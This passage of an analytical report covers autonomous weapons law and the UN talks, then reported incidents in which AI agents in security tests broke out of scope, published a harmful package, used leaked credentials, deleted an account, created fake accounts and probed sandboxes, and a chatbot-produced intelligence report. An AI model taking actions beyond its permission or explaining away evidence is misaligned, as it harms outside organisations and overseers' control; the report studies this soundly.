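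Opponents of these weapons also believe the duties fall on people. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to United Nations talks in March, welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility or accountability to machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role under the Geneva Conventions, reasons that if people must comply with the law, they must be able to foresee and limit what their weapons do. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target humans, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

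The *Law of War Manual* gives the argument for machine judgement less support than it needs. If the law does not require the weapon to decide whether an attack is lawful, then the governor's approval of an attack has no legal standing. The commander makes the legal judgement when she sends the weapon out. She has to predict how the governor will behave, as a gunner has to know how widely his shells scatter. She would need to know how often it lets an unlawful attack through in the place where she intends to use it.

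Human Rights Watch objects that a commander may not be able to know how an autonomous weapon will behave, and that nobody will then answer for the result. It has argued since 2012 that a court could hardly convict a commander for an attack she did not foresee, or a programmer who worked on the weapon years earlier, and that punishing a machine is pointless. The Pentagon's position implies that the commander answers for launching a weapon she did not understand well enough. That reply works for errors that testing revealed or should have revealed, but it is much less convincing if a weapon passed every reasonable test and then attacked a bus for reasons its makers cannot reconstruct.

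### Conditions fixed in advance

Commanders already set conditions for attacks they will not see. An artillery officer who gives an order at noon for a barrage at six o'clock has to judge in advance what will be in the target area, and nobody thinks this is unlawful in itself. The question is how many of the legal judgments an attack requires she can make beforehand.

Proportionality is the hardest duty for a machine to judge. Anews reports that the UN human rights office doubts machines can make the complex assessments international law requires. Human Rights Watch has long argued that proportionality requires a reasonable commander to judge the particular case.

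Armies nevertheless put numbers on proportionality. In Iraq, American forces used a cut-off for expected civilian deaths to determine who would weigh those deaths against the value of the target. A strike above the cut-off went to a more senior officer for approval, and a strike below it could still be excessive if the target was trivial. In Arkin's design, a similar number replaces this weighing during the mission, so the existing practice is not a precedent for it.

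A forecast also goes out of date. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty of this kind. The duty seldom matters after firing a shell that flies for 40 seconds. It matters a great deal for a drone that searches for two hours, and if nobody is watching, no person can see that the attack should be stopped.

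Software can check for changes that somebody expected. The patrol drone could count the people near the radar again just before it fires, and hold fire if the number has risen. It has no rule for changes that nobody listed, such as the radar's crew coming outside to wave a bedsheet, or local commanders agreeing on a truce at one o'clock. A designer can add an instruction to hold fire in any unforeseen situation, but the drone would have to recognise that a situation is unforeseen, which is another judgement without an outside check.

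Limits on time, place and target type are the best available reply, because they shorten the period in which the commander's forecast can prove wrong. The ICRC has proposed such limits for the weapons it would not ban. With them, the premise about advance conditions is fairly strong for a weapon that searches an empty stretch of sea for warships for ten minutes, but weak for one that searches a town for armed men all afternoon. The limits don't help with an authority condition such as the truce, which can change within those ten minutes.

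### Comparing a machine with a soldier

Arkin claims that robots, though not perfect, could break the law less often than people do. A robot does not take revenge for a dead friend or shoot out of fear. He also points to how badly people behave. When Army mental-health specialists surveyed American soldiers and marines in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to having mistreated noncombatants, for instance by damaging their property unnecessarily.

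But soldiers harm civilians for two reasons. Some mistake a civilian for a fighter, and some recognise a civilian and attack anyway. If *e* is the share of civilians a soldier misidentifies and *v* the share of the others he attacks anyway, the share he wrongly attacks is

*e* + (1 − *e*)*v*.

A governor can reduce *v* to zero, but the machine will still misidentify some civilians, at a rate *m*. It does better than the soldier only if *m* is lower than his combined rate of misidentification and deliberate attack. Suppose that, among 1,000 civilians, a soldier misidentifies 2% and deliberately attacks 0.3% of the rest. He wrongly attacks about 23. A machine that misidentifies 3% wrongly attacks 30, even though it makes no deliberate attacks in violation of the rules. Arkin would be right if the machine misidentified only 1%, because it would then wrongly attack 10.

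These numbers are invented, but they show what evidence the argument needs. The survey covers attitudes and deliberate misconduct, so it bears on *v*. Arkin's simulations gave the governor the correct classification, so they could not measure *m*. The premise about reliability is therefore a testable hypothesis, and the answer will differ between weapons. Few things near a warship at sea resemble it, but a man with a rifle in a village may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer.

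The governor cannot correct the robot's vision classifier, because the classifier supplies the governor's description of the world. If the classifier labels a wedding as a gathering of fighters, the governor finds no prohibition against attacking it. Arkin separated the software that proposes an attack from the software that permits it, which is more than many designs do, but both rely on the same evidence, so the robot still certifies for itself the facts used to permit an attack.

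Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports a further difficulty that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, raised with members of a congressional human rights commission. He said that statistical AI can fail differently from ordinary software, and that a small change in its inputs can produce a very different output. Soldiers also make mistakes, but other soldiers can usually guess when they are likely to. Many copies of the same classifier can also make the same mistake on the same day.

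Arkin can fairly reply that these are reasons to improve classifiers and to keep bad ones out of the field, and vision software has improved enormously since 2009. But better classification would help a machine distinguish civilians from combatants without giving it better grounds for deciding what harm is excessive.

### Holding fire

A soldier at a checkpoint may die while waiting to see whether an approaching car contains a bomb. If a robot waits instead and the car explodes, the army loses a machine. Arkin argues that a robot needs no right of self-defence as an excuse for killing civilians, and should be designed to put their lives above its own survival. He concedes that nothing guarantees its builders will do this.

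The advantage of being able to wait before firing is real, but it comes from taking the soldier out of danger, not from letting the machine judge. A remotely piloted drone can also wait, and a person still decides when to fire. Autonomy adds to this advantage only if the pilot is too slow or the radio link fails.

Waiting can also endanger other people. If a robot guards a convoy, the soldiers behind it are at risk while it waits, as the Patriot crews would have been if they had held fire against a real missile. The premise holds best for an attacking weapon with nobody to protect. In that case, the commander can usually wait too, and ask a person.

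### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not settle whether a machine may judge that force is permitted. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires builders to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require anyone to approve each attack. A commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may have exercised an appropriate level of judgement. An official quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) stressed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon but sets requirements.

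Those requirements apply mostly to design and testing. Developers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. Operators must be able to understand its status and switch it off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates it must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

When the U.S. Department of Defense announced the 2023 text, it explained that autonomous weapons also need a special review before development and again before deployment, unless they are exempt. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For deployment, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

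The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator has selected the targets,
- supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets,
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit, and
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

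These weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive does not apply at all to mines or cyber tools. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, added in 2023, makes it easier to field weapons that protect other machines, which is in tension with Arkin's hope that robots would accept their own destruction. The exemption for crewed sites covers systems such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode with its crew supervising.

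The review can establish that a type of weapon usually judges its conditions well, but it does not check a particular attack. Officials reviewing the patrol drone would study its target library, test results and operator instructions, perhaps two years before the flight. They could not know whether a decoy would be beside the road at 13:20 on the day, or whether the commander would have just withdrawn her release. The commander decides whether to use the weapon in a particular place, but its own judgement may be the only one made about a single engagement.

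Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review process under the 2012 version. A year later, a spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so commentators had to judge the 2023 version of the policy by its text. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the department had designed it to get autonomous weapons into service. Human Rights Watch called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks, but also a sign that the Pentagon took the matter seriously.

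### The 2026 revision

The White House memorandum that ordered an update of the directive also requires yearly reviews afterwards, CSIS notes. A week after the memorandum came out in June 2026, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly-fire deaths. He also asked how the Pentagon would stop an adversary from manipulating a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. On 16 September, after the 90-day deadline for the update had passed, Military Times still described the 2023 directive as setting the standard for human judgement.

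The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing current practice, so this can be true alongside the doctrine's description of a possible future.

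In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to Congress's annual defence bill that would keep authority over lethal force with humans. The provision's effect would depend largely on what counts as authority, since the *Law of War Manual* already treats a commander who launches an autonomous weapon as the responsible person.

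### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In a resolution on the talks, the UN General Assembly urged the convention's members to finish a set of "elements" for an agreement, with a view to future negotiations. The chair of a group of government experts told a UN preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

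On the last day of the talks, the American and Russian delegations had negotiators remove from the draft a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI before a strike, according to Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian account of Washington Post reporting. The requirement, which bears directly on self-certification, was dropped to reach consensus. Negotiators also removed requirements that AI systems act "predictably" and "reliably". The Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the closed sessions, so the account of who pushed for what may be one-sided.

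The deleted rule would have required a second judgement after the machine's classification and before the weapon fired. Without an exception, it would also have ruled out some defensive systems that fire faster than a person can check. That is a serious objection to a universal rule, but a much weaker one to a rule for planned attacks, where a person usually has time to check.

In November the convention's members met in Geneva for the seventh of the review conferences they hold every five years. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and its allies called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Most countries supported a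 binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, and the convention makes decisions by consensus.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group has two years to do so and will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. According to Anews, the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution of a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

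The existing law of war still applies to autonomous weapons. If a commander must have a person check the target her weapon has selected, that duty comes from the general rule on feasible precautions, and she is usually the first to decide what is feasible.

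## AI agents that conclude they are authorised

The patrol drone stored its commander's release as a message, so an investigator could at least find out what she had sent. An AI agent often has no message that covers the step it is about to take. For example, a user asks it to find out why some payments failed, and during the work it comes across a colleague's password or a supplier's server. Whether it may use them is an authority condition, because it depends on what their owners have decided. If nobody has told the agent, it has only clues, such as the wording of the task, the names of the machines and a working connection.

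An agent may infer that it is allowed to use a server because it can connect to it, but a working connection shows only that the server is reachable. People make this kind of inference too, but a contractor who is unsure can usually phone someone, while an agent that runs unattended for a day has to guess or stop.

The most detailed evidence on how agents guess comes from an assessment published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. It covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. Anthropic was reporting on its own incidents, and outsiders can check only part of its account because it has released the transcript of only the most serious one.

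### Four models in one kind of exercise

AI developers use capture-the-flag exercises to measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret information, the "flag", from a simulated network. In all four incidents, the prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. No prompt listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run lasted 10 to 34 hours, without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

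Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents on 30 July. The company had reviewed about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. A fourth incident became known in August, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user records from a real company and deleted an account.

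| Model | What it wrote about its targets | What it treated as permission | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | They were simulated | Attacking a simulation harms nobody | Time ran out |
| Internal research model | They were in a sealed copy of the internet; later, one was a real company | They were other competitors' exercise targets | It stopped by itself |
| Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company | The company was within reach and shared the fictional target's name | The company's system stopped responding |
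| Early version of Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | The exercise itself | It used up its allowance of text |

Words like "believed" need care here. Researchers can observe what a model does, how it answers questions, and what it writes to itself before each action (its chain of thought), but Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

### A false premise from the operator

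In these exercises, the sentence "you have no internet access" described the model's network connection, but it also stood in for a rule about which machines the model was authorised to attack. If the sentence is true, every machine the model can reach belongs to the exercise and the organisers have agreed to attacks on it, so they don't need to list the permitted targets. If the connection is live, the same reasoning makes every machine on the internet a permitted target.

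The people who set up the test are responsible for this failure, and a careful human tester could also have been misled, at least at first. Security exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, Anthropic asked its outside testers to state what is in and out of scope and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An agent that finds a working connection can conclude that a claim of no internet access is false, but an instruction not to access the internet still applies.

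The false premise does not explain everything the models did. Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in a test for which the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against lumping such cases together, but thinks their common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

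### Evidence read with bias

Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action. At its 81st, it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, it wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then decided that the internet was probably simulated. According to the July account, it decided this because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates and because the systems showed a date in 2026. The certificates and the date were genuine.

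To measure how the model had interpreted its evidence, Anthropic showed each result from the run to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 that had seen nothing else of the task. The fresh instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only three results that way, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest.

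The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because the fresh instances had not read the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. A reader who trusts that assurance should discount a single odd result. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the internet is simulated, and each result is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After one result, the probability that the internet is real is only about 3%. After five it is 71%, and after ten it is 99.8%. So the false assurance can excuse the first few misreadings but not hundreds of them. This calculation assumes the results are independent. If the organisers had built an elaborate imitation, one explanation would account for many results and the probability would rise more slowly, but it should not fall.

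Mythos 5 seemed to acknowledge possible effects on real systems less often as it carried out its plan. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers that acknowledged this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model settled on its plan. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

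The internal research model tried harder to find out whether its environment was real. The exercise had shut down its target after 24 hours, and the model found the internet while looking for it. It used about 50,000 tokens, or fragments of text, to test whether this was the real internet, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. It had labelled 31% of its evidence as real, while fresh instances labelled 66% as real. When Anthropic replayed this part of the exercise, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When asked afterwards whether it had treated the evidence unevenly, it admitted at least some bias in every answer.

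That model acted carefully up to a point. It identified that its permission depended on an open question, and it ran tests. But it also evaluated the results itself, when it could finish its task only by finding another target.

### Changing the evidence to test the stated reason

A model's stated reason for acting may have little influence on whether it acts. To test this, Anthropic *resampled* the transcripts. Researchers edited a transcript shortly before a decision, let the model continue from that point many times, and counted how often it still took the action. If a model attacks because it thinks it is authorised, signs that it is not authorised should make it attack less often.

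Opus 4.7 passed this test. The table shows how often it acted against the real company after each edit.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to alter data, get past a login or scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
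| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record made no difference because Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real. The notice and the operator's note were about permission, and both changed what the model did. Opus 4.7 was right to treat whether the company was real and whether it had permission to act as separate conditions, but it had assumed that it had permission.

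The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. In replays of the moment when it was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the internet might be real about 11% of the time. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised this to about 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without the evidence. Anthropic infers that awareness of possible harm is not enough to deter the model.

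Mentioning the possibility did not necessarily mean that the model took it seriously. When researchers asked afterwards whether its actions might affect real people or systems, only 17% of the answers acknowledged that they might, compared with 10% without the added evidence, and the error bars overlap. The evidence may not have persuaded the model. When researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so.

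Both interpretations are unfavourable to the model. Either it acted regardless of whether its targets were real, or it went ahead until it had near-certain proof that they were. The second would make it a fail-open gate, which allows action by default, whereas a fuze prevents detonation until its arming conditions are met.

Researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was a real outside system, and its answer was 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead despite that, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2%. Even if 5% was accurate, it is high for an exercise that developers repeat thousands of times, because about 50 in every 1,000 runs would hit somebody's real system.

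In a further experiment, researchers inserted a reminder, as if from the user, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. This should have settled what the model was authorised to do. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The reminder was still in the model's input, word for word, when it kept working past the limit. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and observed it in the two other incidents it studied in depth.

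### Scope that nobody granted

Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name. When questioned later, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real and in 75% that it was authorised to enter the company's system. It gave the highest average probability, 47%, to the company having made an arrangement with the organisers.

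Nothing in the prompt mentioned such an arrangement. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had none, but it raised the issue unprompted in only 1.5% of replays. The model never looked for evidence about permission, so its mistake did not depend on misreading any.

The early version of Opus 4.6 failed in the same way. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of the passages in its chain of thought. When asked whether it was authorised, it always answered that it was.

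The organisers could only permit attacks on their own systems, or on those of someone who had agreed, so no prompt could have authorised either model to enter a stranger's database. The prompts set no limit on where to look for the flag. If every reachable machine had belonged to the organisers, it would have been reasonable to read this as leaving the choice of targets to the models. As it was, the omission at most makes their mistake easier to understand.

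### A later check that may not exist

An agent can also act without approval because it expects a later chance to ask for it. Suppose a user asks an agent to fill in an insurance claim but wants to make the final decision herself. The agent presses "Submit" because many such sites then show a summary with a second button. This site has no second button and files the claim at once. The agent knew that it needed the user's approval but was wrong about where the last chance to ask for it was. It had not misread evidence or assumed that it could file the claim.

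Mythos 5 gave a similar argument when researchers asked why it was proceeding despite a 5% chance of harm. It answered that registering an account was not the harmful step and that it would abort if it met an identity check that looked genuine. In the original run, no such check stopped it.

The internal research model made a similar promise. Researchers asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It answered no 225 times out of 300, but in 210 of those cases it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. A promise to stop at real targets offers no protection if the agent also decides which targets are real.

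These four failures need different remedies. The operator can correct a false premise before the run begins. Agents assume scope less often if they have a list of permitted systems. An imagined gate does no harm if the real one comes before the first irreversible step. Biased reading is the hardest to fix from outside, because more evidence helps little if the agent explains it away.

### Agents that stopped or tried to

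The internal research model eventually saw a real company's name, declared it out of scope and ended its attack unprompted. The July account treated this as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

The model rarely stopped within ten actions, but it might have stopped before long if the runs had continued. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of all runs would stop within 120 actions and about 90% within 400. But if the same misreading governed every later decision, the chances would not accumulate, and the model could continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

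The model stopped every time researchers began its next passage of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

The models were also more likely to stop if they were told they could. In another experiment, researchers told the internal model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model quit within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was down. It quit in 40% of replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

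The early Opus 4.6 model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's software, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. In all four incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no goal beyond solving the exercise. These results suggest that clear limits and a working way to abort would have prevented much of the damage, though neither would have corrected how Mythos 5 interpreted its evidence.

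### Why Anthropic withdrew its July reading

In July the company had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model). On that view, the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated, and the prompt had given them reason to think so. The evidence for this belief was what the models wrote in their chains of thought.

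*claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that this defence needs a better account of what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated. If the wish to finish a task shapes the model's reasoning, the decision to go ahead may have produced the stated belief rather than resulted from it.

By the end of August Anthropic was blaming the models as well as the set-up, and in September it gave up the July claim. It wrote that, in its hurry to disclose the incidents, it had drawn overly strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. In effect, it had relied on the models' own word that they had acted in good faith. One of its automated monitors would have made the same mistake, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the targets were simulated.

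The September assessment tested the stated beliefs with the fresh instances, questions and resampling described above. Anthropic also used experimental tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. Of 234 actions for which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, 44 carried an internal signal that the surroundings were real. But these tools can produce descriptions with no basis in the model, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive. The company found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

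The new reading has weaknesses, because other AI models classified most of the answers and a Claude model simulated the systems under attack in longer replays. But the comparisons between edited and unedited transcripts don't depend on what a model says about itself, and Anthropic's revised conclusion made its products look worse. Anthropic still thinks, as it did in July, that none of this would have happened if someone had sealed the test environment properly.

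### Replications with newer models

Four incidents are too few to show how often a model will behave like this, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one, a model could find the flag only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%, the lowest rate.

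Anthropic advises caution about the absolute figures. An automated auditor ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often an agent in ordinary use faces an impossible task with unclear limits. The models were also correct whenever they concluded that they were in a simulation. In every run with severe harm, the model had described at least part of its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of such runs, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

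In a second set of tests, the models received ordinary programming jobs, unrelated to hacking, that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their *sandbox*, the closed environment they worked in. Mythos 5 tried this in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its models in these tests, but its own chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

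### Why a model might lean towards permission

Anthropic looked for a link between the bias and the training that rewards its models for finishing tasks, and found mixed evidence. It flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes. The most common form was an argument that the tests would not check for a violation. The rate did not rise during training, which counts against the idea that the rewards directly taught the bias.

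Many training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its environment is real may have learned to guess that it is not. In a few training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. It once decided to pay with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

Anthropic has some deliberately impossible training tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with an early set of these tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is the clearest evidence that training can reduce the bias, although Anthropic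 has not identified a single root cause.

### What outside investigators found

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond AISI's exercise in nine out of 43 runs. In the worst run, it mistook a real open-source software project for part of the simulated network and submitted harmful code. When the project's maintainer rejected the code, the model created fake accounts to argue for it. The maintainer refused again, and AISI (2026) found that the attempt had caused no real-world harm.

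Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model's faulty arguments all supported the conclusion that the targets were simulated. Honest mistakes would presumably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion.

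AISI also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic that had a different result. When researchers added a warning about harm to real people to the model's notes before the attack began, the share of replays in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. The wording may explain the difference, since Anthropic warned of harm and AISI only described the target. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped unprompted in 2% of replays, and in 5% when it saw explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the attack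 in 0% to 13% of replays.

Anthropic has given METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks to investigate the four earlier incidents. METR's 5 November report on the company was separate from this investigation and concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thinks such investigations should establish how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it would have done worse in other circumstances, and whether the behaviour stems from particular parts of its training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

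Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Such awareness could distort the results in either direction. A model may attack more freely, as Mythos 5 did, if it thinks its targets are fake, or hold back if it thinks someone is grading its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model wrote that nothing was real.

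## Reports and logs that certify what they record

The models in Anthropic's tests acted on their own mistaken conclusions. People may also act on a mistaken conclusion in a report without knowing how it was reached. In the spring of 2026, such a report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The report on the Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported for CNN in September that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

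According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's article at length, a special operations analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo, into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

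The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with aircraft in the air and armed personnel getting ready to board, when officials took a closer look at the report. They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the material wrong. They halted the operation before anyone boarded, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. As in some false alarms in nuclear early warning, people stopped a mistaken response by rechecking the evidence. Ynetnews doesn't explain why officials looked again, so it may have been a routine step or the result of one officer's doubt.

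The whole story rests on CNN's unnamed sources. There were four, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific special operations command, which had supplied the information about the manifest, responded to CNN's questions. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, all four sources said that the military had moved towards an interception, but only two described the boarding party. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

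CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* says it is also unclear which checks the report went through and whether the analyst knew of the error. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the chatbot made something up or misread an ambiguous entry, such as one for a machine part with both civilian and nuclear uses.

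### How a claim outlives its verification status

A claim's *verification status* is the information attached to it about whether anyone has checked it and, if so, who. The commanders apparently received the claim that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme without being told that a chatbot had inferred this from the manifest and nobody had checked it.

Armed forces have long had a way to record this status. NATO countries grade intelligence with a letter for the source's reliability and a digit for the information's credibility. B2 means a usually reliable source and probably true information, while F6 means that neither can be judged. An unchecked inference by a chatbot would deserve a grade close to F6. Ynetnews mentions no grade on the ship report, but says that military decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable.

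Readers therefore took the format as a sign that a report had been verified. An officer who has read hundreds of these reports has learned to assume that a trained analyst worked on each one. That inference was sound as long as only an analyst's work could produce a report in that format, but the format is no longer evidence of that work once software can fill it with any text.

The approval step had a similar weakness to the patrol drone's, although this was not self-certification in the same sense, because the boarding was not the chatbot's own action. As far as anyone has disclosed, the evidence for boarding was a single report, and only its appearance suggested that someone had checked it. The ship's cargo was physical, so officials could have asked for other evidence of it before any aircraft took off.

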